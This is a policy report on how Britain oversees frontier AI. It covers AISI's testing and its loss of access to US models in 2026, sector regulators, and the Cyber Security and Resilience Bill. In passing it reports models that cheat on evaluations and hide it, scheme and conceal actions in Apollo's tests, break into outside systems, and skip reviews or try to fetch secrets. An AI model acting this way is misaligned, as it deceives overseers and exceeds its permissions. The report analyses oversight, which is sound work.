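How well a model works depends partly on who uses it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial with 68 medical students. Those who had a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students probably know better than the general public which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to ignore. If a regulator saw only the students' results, it might approve a chatbot for the public that works well only for people with medical training.

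Trials like these can be run quickly and at moderate cost. The British researchers collected their data in less than eight weeks and paid their 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. The doctors' and researchers' time must have cost far more, but a regulator could still afford several such trials a year.

### Models that behave differently under test

A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

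The resulting errors can make a model look better or worse than it is. A model that holds back its abilities will seem less capable than it is, and one that behaves better when it detects a test will seem more trustworthy. A model that breaks the rules of a test may seem more capable, because it gets the right result without doing the task.

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that there were five models and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its attempts. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked.

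AISI checks test records by hand before it publishes scores, and it knows of no published score that was inflated by cheating it missed. But this takes time, which testers may not have just before a release. AISI also expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve.

Monitoring a product in ordinary use avoids part of this problem, because there is no test for the model to detect. But it happens after release, so a serious failure may hurt someone before it is detected. That risk is acceptable when the failure is a mistake in an appointment letter, but not when it involves a pathogen.

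### Dangers that travel with the model

The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument is much weaker when the concern is that a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons. A hospital can have a nurse check the model's output before it affects a patient, but someone trying to break into the hospital's network will not add such a check and can choose whichever setting makes the model most useful. Testers therefore need to know the most that the model can do, and the best way to find out is to test the model itself.

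Testing a model in a particular use would add little here. A bank testing a customer assistant has no reason to ask it about viruses, and most banks could not judge the answer.

Testers also learn more when a model shows a dangerous ability than when it doesn't. A model that takes over a simulated company network without cheating clearly has the skills to do so, but a model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards, according to Bengio and colleagues. This was a sensible way to use imperfect tests, because the companies did not assume their models were safe just because the tests hadn't proved them dangerous.

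Some dangers appear before anyone adopts a product. In summer 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Mondaq (2026) reported that the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests with it. As with OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, a sector regulator had no customer to examine.

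The setting still mattered, because the models could not have reached anyone without the internet connection. The setting also affects the other dangers. AISI's tests on undefended networks cannot show how a well-defended bank would fare. Bengio and colleagues write that it remains hard to know how far the difficulty of getting materials and equipment would stop someone with good instructions for a weapon. But in these cases the setting is the whole country's defences, which the NCSC and other security agencies understand better than the MHRA or the FCA does.

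Central tests are also good at finding faults that many products share. If one model runs tools in hospitals, banks and schools, a single weakness in the model can cause failures in all of them at once. It makes more sense to test the model for that weakness once than to rely on one of those institutions to notice it.

### What each test can find

The evidence supports dividing the work by type of risk. AISI should look for dangerous abilities and shared faults, and regulators and deployers should measure mistakes and unfairness where they happen.

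| Risk | What a test of the model can find | What a test in use can find |
|---|---|---|
| Help with hacking or weapons | The best evidence available before release, though a low score does not rule the danger out | Very little |
| Weak safeguards | Known kinds of attack, and some new ones | Attacks that the testers did not think of |
| Agents that exceed their instructions | A tendency to do so, unless the model behaves better under test | How much damage the agent's permissions allow |
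| Faults that many products share | The fault itself, once for everyone | A few odd cases in each organisation |
| Mistakes that hurt patients or customers | A rough error rate | How many mistakes people catch, and what the others cost |
| Unfair treatment | Biased answers to standard questions | Who actually loses out from the decisions |
| Staff who trust AI too much or lose skills | Almost nothing | Changes over months or years |

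Tests of AI in use are also still unproven. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute found limited evidence that current ways of checking AI in the public sector work, and warned that many relied on organisations assessing themselves, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026). A hospital that fills in its own checklist may learn less than it would from a good laboratory test. In *New rules?*, a study of how Britain regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions, Davies and Smakman (2024) recommend monitoring AI products after they go on sale, but they also found that some industries do such monitoring rather badly, partly for lack of money.

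A study could settle much of the remaining disagreement by putting, say, four models to each of five uses, such as sorting patients, drafting letters and answering bank customers' questions. AISI would test the models and predict which of the 20 combinations would do the most harm. The relevant regulators would make their own predictions from short trials with real users. Both would publish their predictions in advance. Independent researchers would then spend a year counting serious mistakes and their consequences, using the same definitions for every combination and recording every update to the models.

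If harm varied mainly between models, and AISI predicted it well, hospitals and banks could rely much more on central tests. If the same model did little harm in one use and a lot in another, the case for testing in each sector would be much stronger. To keep the study ethical, the researchers would include only products that regulators already allowed.

Such a study would not work for rare disasters, because a year without one proves very little. For hacking, the NCSC could compare AISI's results with the attacks it sees in the following months, and check whether criminals use models in the ways AISI predicted. For biological weapons, nobody can wait for the outcome, so ministers will have to rely on expert judgement and trials of the separate steps.

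## Whether one national institute can keep its access and its independence

AISI can look for dangerous abilities only in the models it can access. If it lost that access, or came under pressure to avoid awkward findings, no other public body could quickly take over. In September 2026 it lost access to some of the most capable models, at least for a while.

### Seventeen days in autumn

At the start of September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, its most advanced model for biology and hacking, to a group of vetted American organisations but not to AISI. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, British national security officials feared that AISI might stop getting the newest models, and some suspected that the American government had asked Anthropic to hold this one back.

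Anthropic told AISI that nobody outside the United States had the model but did not explain why, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. In the Commons on 9 September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the report. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also make the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release the previous week.

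An explanation came on 24 September. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, citing Politico, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Burnham was at the UN in New York that week, proposing that AISI play a leading role in AI safety worldwide.

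The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced the next day that AISI was testing the latest models. When reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

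*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but this is a poor measure of what AISI missed. By the end of that period, AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for more than five weeks, and Narayan did not say whether it now had the model. The one model he named, Gemini 4 Argon, comes from Google, whereas the reports had mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

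In late September, the White House made a request, Anthropic apparently complied, and the White House later changed its mind. British ministers could only lobby. The reason for Anthropic's earlier decision on Mythos 5.1 is less certain. An American official told Politico that the policy had been for the US to review "every new frontier model" first, but AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. American agencies may have already finished reviewing Astra, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

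The problem arose because one government, in Washington, has authority over most of the companies that build frontier models. The same request would have shut out five British regulators if each had run its own testing team, so Britain's decision to concentrate testing in one institute did not cause it.

### The June export order

Anthropic had good reason to take an informal request seriously. On 12 June the US Commerce Department had sent it an "is-informed letter", a notice that a particular company needs a licence to export a particular product. Anthropic then needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreign employees in its American offices. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, called the step unprecedented.

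Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. The department and the company then negotiated in private for 18 days, according to a letter to the department released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). The department did not at first disclose its security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak. Testers can find jailbreaks in nearly every model, so the department could have stopped almost any model on the same grounds.

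Members of Congress objected to how the department made the decision. In a letter, Representative Liccardo's office (2026) asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the agencies and outside evaluators who worked on them. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

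The Commerce Department already had a body that could judge a jailbreak in CAISI, AISI's American counterpart. In May, CAISI had announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But Liccardo had to ask who had evaluated the models, because the department had not told Congress whether CAISI's scientists had taken part.

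This makes the order a useful example for people who want a testing agency with a basis in law. If an Act had required the department to get CAISI's assessment and publish its reasons, Anthropic would have known what to fix, and Congress could have judged whether a narrow jailbreak justified shutting down two products worldwide. The same argument applies in Britain, where ministers can ignore AISI's advice without disclosing it.

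CAISI's record also shows that an official tester can stop publishing some of its results. In August, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on how Chinese models could manipulate the content they produce. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, but anyone can check his claim against what CAISI publishes.

In July the Commons science committee cited the order, and later limits on OpenAI's models, in warning that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, relying on one unnamed source, that the White House had asked OpenAI in June to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government approved. CNBC later reported that the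 administration was also deciding which organisations got early access to the two companies' models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

### What a British law would have changed

A British law would have mattered more in September, when the White House made a request, than in June, when the Commerce Department issued an order, because a request is easier to refuse. If Parliament had given AISI a right to test new models, Anthropic could have told the White House that British law required it to hand over Mythos 5.1. Refusing the request would still have been risky, since the Commerce Department had shown that it could issue an order overnight. Under such an order, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to obey the British law.

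A duty to submit models before their release in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic released it only to American organisations. To cover such a model, Parliament would have to apply the duty to any company that does business in Britain, wherever it releases the model. The US government would probably resist that broader law much more strongly.

So a statute might have helped a little in September and would have done almost nothing in June. AISI lost less in June than its dependence might suggest, because it had already tested both models, as a minister told the Lords in an exchange published by Westminster Brief. By July it was running Mythos 5 in its hacking tests. If AISI gets a model several weeks before release, it can get its most important results before anyone cuts off its access, so early access is valuable whether or not a law guarantees it.

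The US government cannot stop AISI from testing an open-weight model that is already public. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3. If AISI lost all access to closed models, it would still see similar hacking skills in open ones a few months later. But criminals would have access to the same open models by then, and the government would lose most of its time to prepare.

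### What companies can influence

Voluntary access also makes it hard for the public to find out who has refused. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that, because of commercial and security sensitivities, the government gives no "running commentary" on which models AISI can test, according to Parallel Parliament.

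A company can therefore turn AISI down with little damage to its reputation. In a May 2024 report, announced in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the Commons science committee had suggested that the government remedy this by naming any developer that refused access and publishing the developer's reasons. If ministers had adopted the idea, AISI itself would have had to report the gap over Mythos 5.1, and MPs would not have had to learn of it from the Financial Times.

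Companies can also ignore what AISI finds. In the Lords exchange, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including ways to get instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said that Anthropic had released the model anyway, but did not say whether it had fixed those weaknesses first. If it had not, AISI could do little except tell ministers.

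Staff who move between companies and government are another possible source of influence. On 2 September The Guardian reported that Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI action plan, was joining Anthropic in a global lobbying role. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest". Anthropic said he would stay out of any ARIA business that involved the company, but within days he resigned as chair. Liam Byrne of the Business and Trade Committee then asked ministers, in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), what checks they had made before agreeing to the arrangement.

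Clifford did not work for AISI, but its staff could face similar temptations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI pays less than the industry. Several of its leaders came from AI companies, and a researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic next year might hesitate to embarrass it. In 2024 a Lords committee warned of "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink" among regulators and in the department that then housed AISI, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. Regulatory capture means officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to oversee.

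AISI's publications give little sign of this so far. In 2026 it published unflattering results about Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which an institute under the companies' control would probably have suppressed. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in the same week that it hired Clifford, so good connections in Britain did not lead it to share the model. But published results cannot show whether AISI softened or dropped others.

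### What ministers can influence

Ministers have more direct control. They dropped bias from AISI's focus in 2025 by announcing a new name, and they moved the institute to the Cabinet Office in 2026 without asking Parliament. They can also change its leadership. Oliver Ilott, Adam Beaumont and Henry de Zoete have all served as director or interim director since September 2025. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the choice of Beaumont, who came from the intelligence service GCHQ, appeared to confirm AISI's focus on national security.

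Burnham's reorganisation has had a mixed reception. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, has criticised changes of this kind for years. It estimated in *Creating and dismantling government departments* (2019) that setting up a department costs about £15 million, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity while staff adjust. AISI moved as a unit and kept Narayan as its minister, so it was probably disrupted much less.

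The reorganisation confused Parliament, and Byrne wrote to the business secretary that week to ask what it meant. He said MPs needed up-to-date information on the department's remit and budget, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). In September he complained to de Zoete that his committee had asked to meet AISI almost two months earlier and had only just received a date, which fell in a parliamentary recess. AISI gave evidence on 13 October. The delay may have been ordinary disorganisation, but AISI would have found it harder to keep MPs waiting if an Act had made it answerable to Parliament.

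On the other hand, the Cabinet Office is close to the prime minister, which makes it easier for AISI to get his attention. On 30 November Burnham told MPs about the institute's warning that AI might outpace human control, and he had the institute publish its letter that afternoon. The letter said current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

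But Burnham chose to publish the letter, and it supported his case for an international agreement on AI. A prime minister who wanted to reassure investors could have kept it private. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which makes AISI's access to American models valuable to his foreign policy. A future minister might hesitate to publish a finding that annoyed the US government, even if everyone at AISI was sure of it.

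Ministers may also give AISI's staff jobs with aims that can conflict, as with Jade Leung's double role at AISI and No 10. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) said she would help Britain "unlock the benefits" of AI as well as prepare for its effects. One person can sensibly do both, and her access to Starmer probably helped AISI. But if she had thought a popular product was unsafe, she would have had to weigh the warning against the growth she was supposed to promote.

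### Other testers

Having several testers protects against mistakes and against pressure on any one of them. The joint AISI and CAISI reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 mainly covered skills such as hacking, biology and programming. Apollo Research, a British testing firm, tested whether the same two models would deceive the people in charge of them, and *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) reports that both sometimes did. In one test, after o1 had acted against its instructions, it kept hiding what it had done in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions.

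Apollo had set up situations in which deception helped the models reach a goal, and in most of the tests it told them to pursue that goal at all costs. The results therefore show what the models could do, and give little evidence of how often they would do it in ordinary use. But the tests covered a danger that the official reports had not.

METR, the American non-profit, did something similar after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August, before the Commons science committee asked Narayan in September for the government's assessment of the attack. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers. Locking up the answers to prevent such an attack would therefore not have removed the motive.

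Companies get some credit for giving outside evaluators access. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a varied group of external testers. But OpenAI chose those testers, and a company that gives evaluators access may still control what they publish, as Anthropic's redactions showed.

Private testers also cannot normally see the classified information that helps AISI judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. They have no equivalent of AISI's daily working relationship with the National Cyber Security Centre to draw on if they find a serious threat to hospitals. METR and Apollo can study deception and how agents behave without the state's help, but they would struggle to replace AISI's work on biological weapons.

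Foreign institutes have access to some secret information, and AISI has agreements with several of them. In May 2026 Britain and Australia agreed that their institutes would share information on what frontier models can do and might exchange staff (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). Such cooperation spreads the work and lets each institute check the other's methods. The agreement would not have replaced AISI's access to Mythos 5.1, because the Australians did not have the model either.

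Suppose three testers each have a 10% chance of losing access to a model in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all three lose it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three are foreign and the cause is an American order that cuts them all off, the chance is 10%, the same as for one tester. Even an American non-profit might have had trouble in June, because the export order covered foreign nationals working in the United States.

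### Four remedies

Each of the usual proposals protects against some kinds of pressure and leaves others untouched.

| Remedy | If a developer is reluctant | If ministers want a new focus, or silence | If Washington objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence by Act of Parliament | Little help | Strong protection, unless Parliament changes the Act | No help |
| Guaranteed access to models | Strong, for models the law covers | Little help | Some help against a request, almost none against an order |
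| A duty to publish | Makes refusals public | Makes silence harder | Makes the gap public |
| Several testers | Another tester may get access | Others can continue work that AISI drops | Helps only if some testers are American |

Britain has already combined the first three in the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces economic forecasts. The OBR has independence by law, a right to government information, and a duty to publish its forecasts even when they are unwelcome to the chancellor. But in September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng announced large tax cuts without asking the OBR for a forecast, and markets reacted badly. In 2024 Parliament let the OBR assess such plans without an invitation. An Act for AISI would need to include a similar power, so that ministers could not avoid an unfavourable assessment by not requesting one.

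The comparison is weaker on access. The OBR gets its information from the British government, which has to obey British law, whereas AISI needs models from companies that answer first to the US government. An independent AISI might also lose some of the help it now gets from ministers. Narayan's lobbying in the autumn was part of the prime minister's wider relationship with Trump, and ministers might work less hard for a body that often criticised them.

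Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, set standards for checking AI in critical infrastructure, and do more research on problems such as identifying AI agents and tracing their actions. Much of that work doesn't require access to unreleased models. The firms would provide some of the overlap that Britain lacks, although the Commerce Department would see them as foreign, just as it does AISI.

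The easiest first step would be a duty to publish, which ministers could adopt immediately without an Act. Every six months AISI could list the developers it had asked for access, the models it had received, how long before release each one arrived, and any problems it had found that a company had not fixed. It could delay or leave out details that would help an attacker. Some companies might share less if they expected to appear in the list, so AISI would have to keep engineers' informal remarks out of it. But a list for autumn 2026 would have shown whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

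## Whether sector regulators leave gaps, and what could fill them

If AISI permanently lost its access to American models, Britain's regulators would keep all their powers. The MHRA could still take a dangerous product off the market, and the ICO could still fine a hospital that leaked patients' records, without the US government's approval. But this only helps with risks that some regulator has the remit, powers and skills to deal with.

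### Three kinds of gap

A gap can exist because no regulator has the remit, or legal responsibility, to deal with a problem, because a regulator has the remit but lacks a power it needs, or because it has both but too few people who understand AI.

Some chatbots may fall outside every regulator's remit. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for search engines and services where people see what other users post, and a chatbot that talks to one person at a time may be neither. In a debate published by Parallel Parliament, an MP said the government has commissioned work on whether loopholes in the Act leave some chatbots unregulated.

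In March 2026 the Lords voted by 203 to 148 to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or gives advice on it, according to de Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. A campaign group had just found that eight out of ten chatbots it tested would help someone plan a shooting. The Home Office minister objected that the offence required no intent and would not reach companies abroad. The government preferred to give ministers a broad power to amend the Online Safety Act. Baroness Kidron replied that this "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection". Ministers got the power but had not used it by mid-October, which supports her criticism.

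In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that regulators lack the power to test an AI system before release or stop a release they think too dangerous. Existing powers can also go unused, which leaves much the same gap. Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a "critical third party", which lets the Bank of England and the FCA oversee a supplier that many banks depend on, such as a cloud or AI company. The Treasury had not designated any company by January 2026, when the Commons Treasury Committee reported on AI.

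The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) is an example of a regulator short of expertise and money. It enforces the Equality Act in every industry, so it has the remit and powers to act when an employer's AI tool rejects applicants because of their race. But its budget stayed at about £17 million a year for most of the decade from 2016, and AI is a small part of its work. AISI gets nearly four times as much, but ministers told it in 2025 not to focus on bias.

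| Gap | Example | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remit | A chatbot that the Online Safety Act may not cover | A change in the law | More experts at existing regulators |
| Remit without a power | Stopping the release of a dangerous model | A new legal power, or using an old one | Joint guidance |
| Powers without expertise | An equality regulator that cannot examine a recruitment tool | Money, borrowed staff or outside testers | Another Act on its own |

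Most of the ten gaps that MPs listed in November were about remit and powers, which is partly why they wanted a new regulator. A new regulator will seem slow and expensive to anyone who thinks the main problem is a lack of expertise.

### Staff and money

In 2024, ministers offered regulators £10 million for AI skills. An equal split among the 14 regulators they had asked for AI plans would have given each about £714,000, enough to employ seven specialists for one year if each costs £100,000 including overheads. The Commons science committee called the sum "clearly insufficient" that May.

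Regulators also started with very different levels of AI expertise. Ofcom said in 2024 that it already had around 60 AI experts. A regulator with that many experts can examine a company's claims itself, while a smaller one may have to accept them.

Having more staff does not guarantee that a regulator will do more. The Bank of England and the FCA are among the best-funded regulators in the country, but the Treasury Committee's main complaint was that they and the Treasury were taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests of how the financial system would cope with an AI-related shock.

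The regulators have done more since then. In November the FCA, the Bank and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, proposed joint guidance on cyber attacks and published examples of good practice with AI. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026), the guidance would create no new rules, but the regulators expect it to make firms review their defences and fill any gaps. The number of cyber incidents reported to the FCA in October was the second-highest monthly total in five years.

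The financial regulators would use a framework written by the NCSC as a "key supervisory benchmark" for judging firms' cyber defences, according to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026). The NCSC supplies the expertise, and the regulators decide what to do about a bank that falls short. AISI could take on the NCSC's role for AI if it published a comparable framework. However, the guidance would not cover British branches of overseas firms, so even a well-run arrangement of this kind can leave gaps.

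Outside finance, the doubts are greater. Twelve regulators enforce Britain's cyber security rules for essential services, and MPs worried earlier in 2026 that these regulators might lack the capacity and technical knowledge for their new duties under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, by the trade association ADS, explains that the bill would also let regulators recover the full cost of this work. That would pay for the work, but regulators would still face a shortage of people to hire.

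### The agent clause

The same Bill contains the government's most direct attempt so far to fill a gap in AI oversight, a clause on AI added after MPs had finished their main work on the Bill. The Bill entered Parliament in November 2025 and left the Commons on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which prompted the government to table the clause on 19 October. The Lords agreed to it a week later.

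According to Telecompaper, the clause is meant to help the government understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and stop them from happening again. It will have little effect until ministers have consulted industry and made regulations, which will contain most of the detail.

Accounts differ on what those regulations could do. Smith, writing in UnHerd two days before the Lords agreed to the clause, thought it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers test their own models, and punish those that refused. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for LBC, describes a power to gather information after a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has caused an incident. Both could be right if an incident triggers the power and inspections and tests are among the ways to investigate it. Smith's reading would give Britain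 something close to the compulsory access that AISI lacks, but only to some companies and perhaps only after damage has been done.

### Whom the clause reaches

The Bill is about organisations whose failure would disrupt the country. They include hospitals, energy and water companies, transport operators, cloud services and online marketplaces. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* lists the additions:

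- medium and large companies that manage other organisations' IT;
- data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten if they serve only their owner;
- companies that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of electricity use by consumer appliances.

AI developers are not on the list. In August, Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a digital service, to find out whether the Bill covered AI models, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

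A developer could still come under the Bill as a "critical supplier". If an electricity company used an AI agent to balance supply and demand, and a failure at the agent's developer could black out a city, the regulator could designate that developer as critical. Supplying a hospital's note-taking tool would probably not qualify the developer, since doctors could temporarily write their own notes. The Bill therefore covers developers based on who depends on them, so a laboratory with a dangerous model but no important British customers might not be covered.

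Smith points out that the route could also apply to the developer of an open-weight model, which an electricity company can download without signing a contract or telling anyone. A Chinese laboratory might then become a critical supplier to a company it had never heard of, and it would have little reason to respond to a British regulator.

The clause may not cover the kind of event that prompted it. Hugging Face is an American company, and the Bill deals with incidents that affect regulated services in Britain. Unless the event had also affected one of those services, ministers might have had no incident to investigate under the Bill.

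### What counts as losing control

Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, asked what sort of event the clause would cover. According to Miller, the minister gave no example and suggested he might have to reply by letter. That is worrying because companies will need to know which incidents count.

Miller's own objection is that a company can't lose oversight it never had. Suppose a hospital lets an agent reorganise its appointments overnight and keeps no record of the agent's actions. The agent cancels 400 operations. The hospital could argue that it hadn't lost control, because it had allowed the agent to change appointments and had never supervised it. A careful hospital that had set limits and watched the agent break them would have a clear duty to explain itself, so the regulations will have to avoid rewarding carelessness.

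Miller works for HelmGuard, a company that monitors AI agents and would benefit from stricter rules, but its experience with its own agents is informative. The agents changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in unapproved software. One tried to fetch secrets from HelmGuard's live systems, but other defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where few people would look.

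None of this caused an incident, so under the Bill a company would report it voluntarily, if at all. In October the Cabinet Office promised to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. Baroness Harding had already proposed requiring regulated organisations to report them within 72 hours. Her proposal also covered any "potential circumstance" that could harm a computer system, which might have produced more reports than regulators could handle. A narrower duty, limited to agents that took unauthorised actions on an essential service's live systems, would produce fewer but more useful reports.

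Onwurah asked her question when the Bill, not yet law, returned to the Commons after the Lords changed it. Once it becomes law, the government will still have to consult industry and make the regulations before any company has a duty under the clause.

### A central power in a sectoral law

The Bill mostly follows the British practice of leaving each industry to its own regulator. The ICO will supervise companies that manage other people's IT, for example, while Ofgem and the energy department will jointly supervise companies that control appliances.

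The agent clause, by contrast, could be used by the government to ask a developer about the whole of a problem that spans several sectors. If one faulty model caused trouble at a power station, a hospital and an airport, for example, three regulators would each see part of the problem. Ministers have in effect accepted that some questions about AI are too general for any of the 12 regulators, though they still reject a general AI regulator.

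Other government amendments would have similar effects. One, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would let ministers order an essential service on national security grounds to stop using a supplier's goods or services, wherever the supplier is based, and to keep the order secret. The amendment does not mention AI, but a minister could presumably use it to remove a particular model from the electricity grid. Another would let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, use these powers. The culture department is responsible for the Bill, but AISI and the government's AI strategy are in the Cabinet Office.

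Lord Holmes, who wants an AI regulator, is uneasy about powers of this sort. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that he told peers the government was building a "parallel high-risk vendor regime" for ministers. A minister with a secret power can act faster than a regulator set up by Parliament, but is harder to challenge, since the regulator would have to follow published procedures and explain its decisions.

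The peers Clement-Jones, Kidron and Harding proposed giving ministers an even stronger power as a last resort. In a catastrophic emergency, a minister could shut down a data centre or a widely used AI system, but would have to report to Parliament within seven days. This power was meant to stop an accident in progress, whereas the agent clause helps to explain one afterwards.

### One regulator for cyber security

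Lord Birt, a former director-general of the BBC, wants to replace the 12 regulators. He told the Lords that Britain needs "a single, focused, dedicated and expert regulator" for cyber security, according to Pinsent Masons. His amendment would create an Office for Cyber Resilience within a year of the Bill becoming law. The Office would set security standards, fine organisations that seriously broke them, and require organisations to adapt to threats from new technologies.

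An invented example illustrates the case for pooling experts. Suppose the 12 regulators have five cyber specialists each, and a serious AI incident needs eight. No regulator could handle one alone, but a single office with all 60 specialists could handle seven at once. Birt also thinks the present rules leave out too much of the economy, so the Office could recommend new industries for ministers to add.

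But the Office's specialists would know less about water pumps or hospital wards than the regulators who visit them every week. Clement-Jones, who supports a single office, proposed his own version, which deals with this by barring the Office from taking over any work until ministers had told Parliament how it would keep expertise in each sector. Moving 12 sets of powers during a rise in AI attacks would also be risky, because staff who are changing employers would have less time to deal with attacks.

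Harding and others in the Lords proposed a cheaper option, in which one existing regulator would lead the rest. The government has rejected the idea of a single regulator, according to Mondaq.

Birt's Office would settle who deals with an AI system that hacks into a power station. It would not help a patient when an AI note-taking tool leaves out their allergy, or a job applicant when a biased program rejects them. An office built around cyber security is therefore unlikely to become the single AI regulator that some people want.

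### The cooperation forum

A milder approach is to leave regulators in charge of their own fields and help them share what they know. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has done this since 2020, when the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom set it up. The FCA joined the next year. The members plan joint research, compare how they read the law, and publish shared guidance. For a year from April 2024, the forum also ran a government-funded trial advice service, which gave companies a single informal answer to each query on behalf of the regulators.

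The forum is good at handling overlaps that look like gaps, such as when an insurer must satisfy both the ICO and the FCA. It can also spread expertise, for example by having Ofcom's AI specialists explain to the CMA how a model works. It has no remit or powers of its own, so it cannot give them to anyone else.

The forum's membership is also a poor match for where people use AI. Of the three regulators with a say over AI in an English hospital, only the ICO is a member. The EHRC, which enforces the Equality Act, is also not a member, so the forum can discuss biased pricing without it.

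In 2021 a Lords committee wanted to put the forum into law and require regulators to consult one another. Ministers preferred to keep it informal. A legal duty would help when regulators disagree, and those cases matter most to a company waiting for an answer. Adding the MHRA and the EHRC to the forum would probably achieve more, and would not need an Act.

### AISI staff inside regulators

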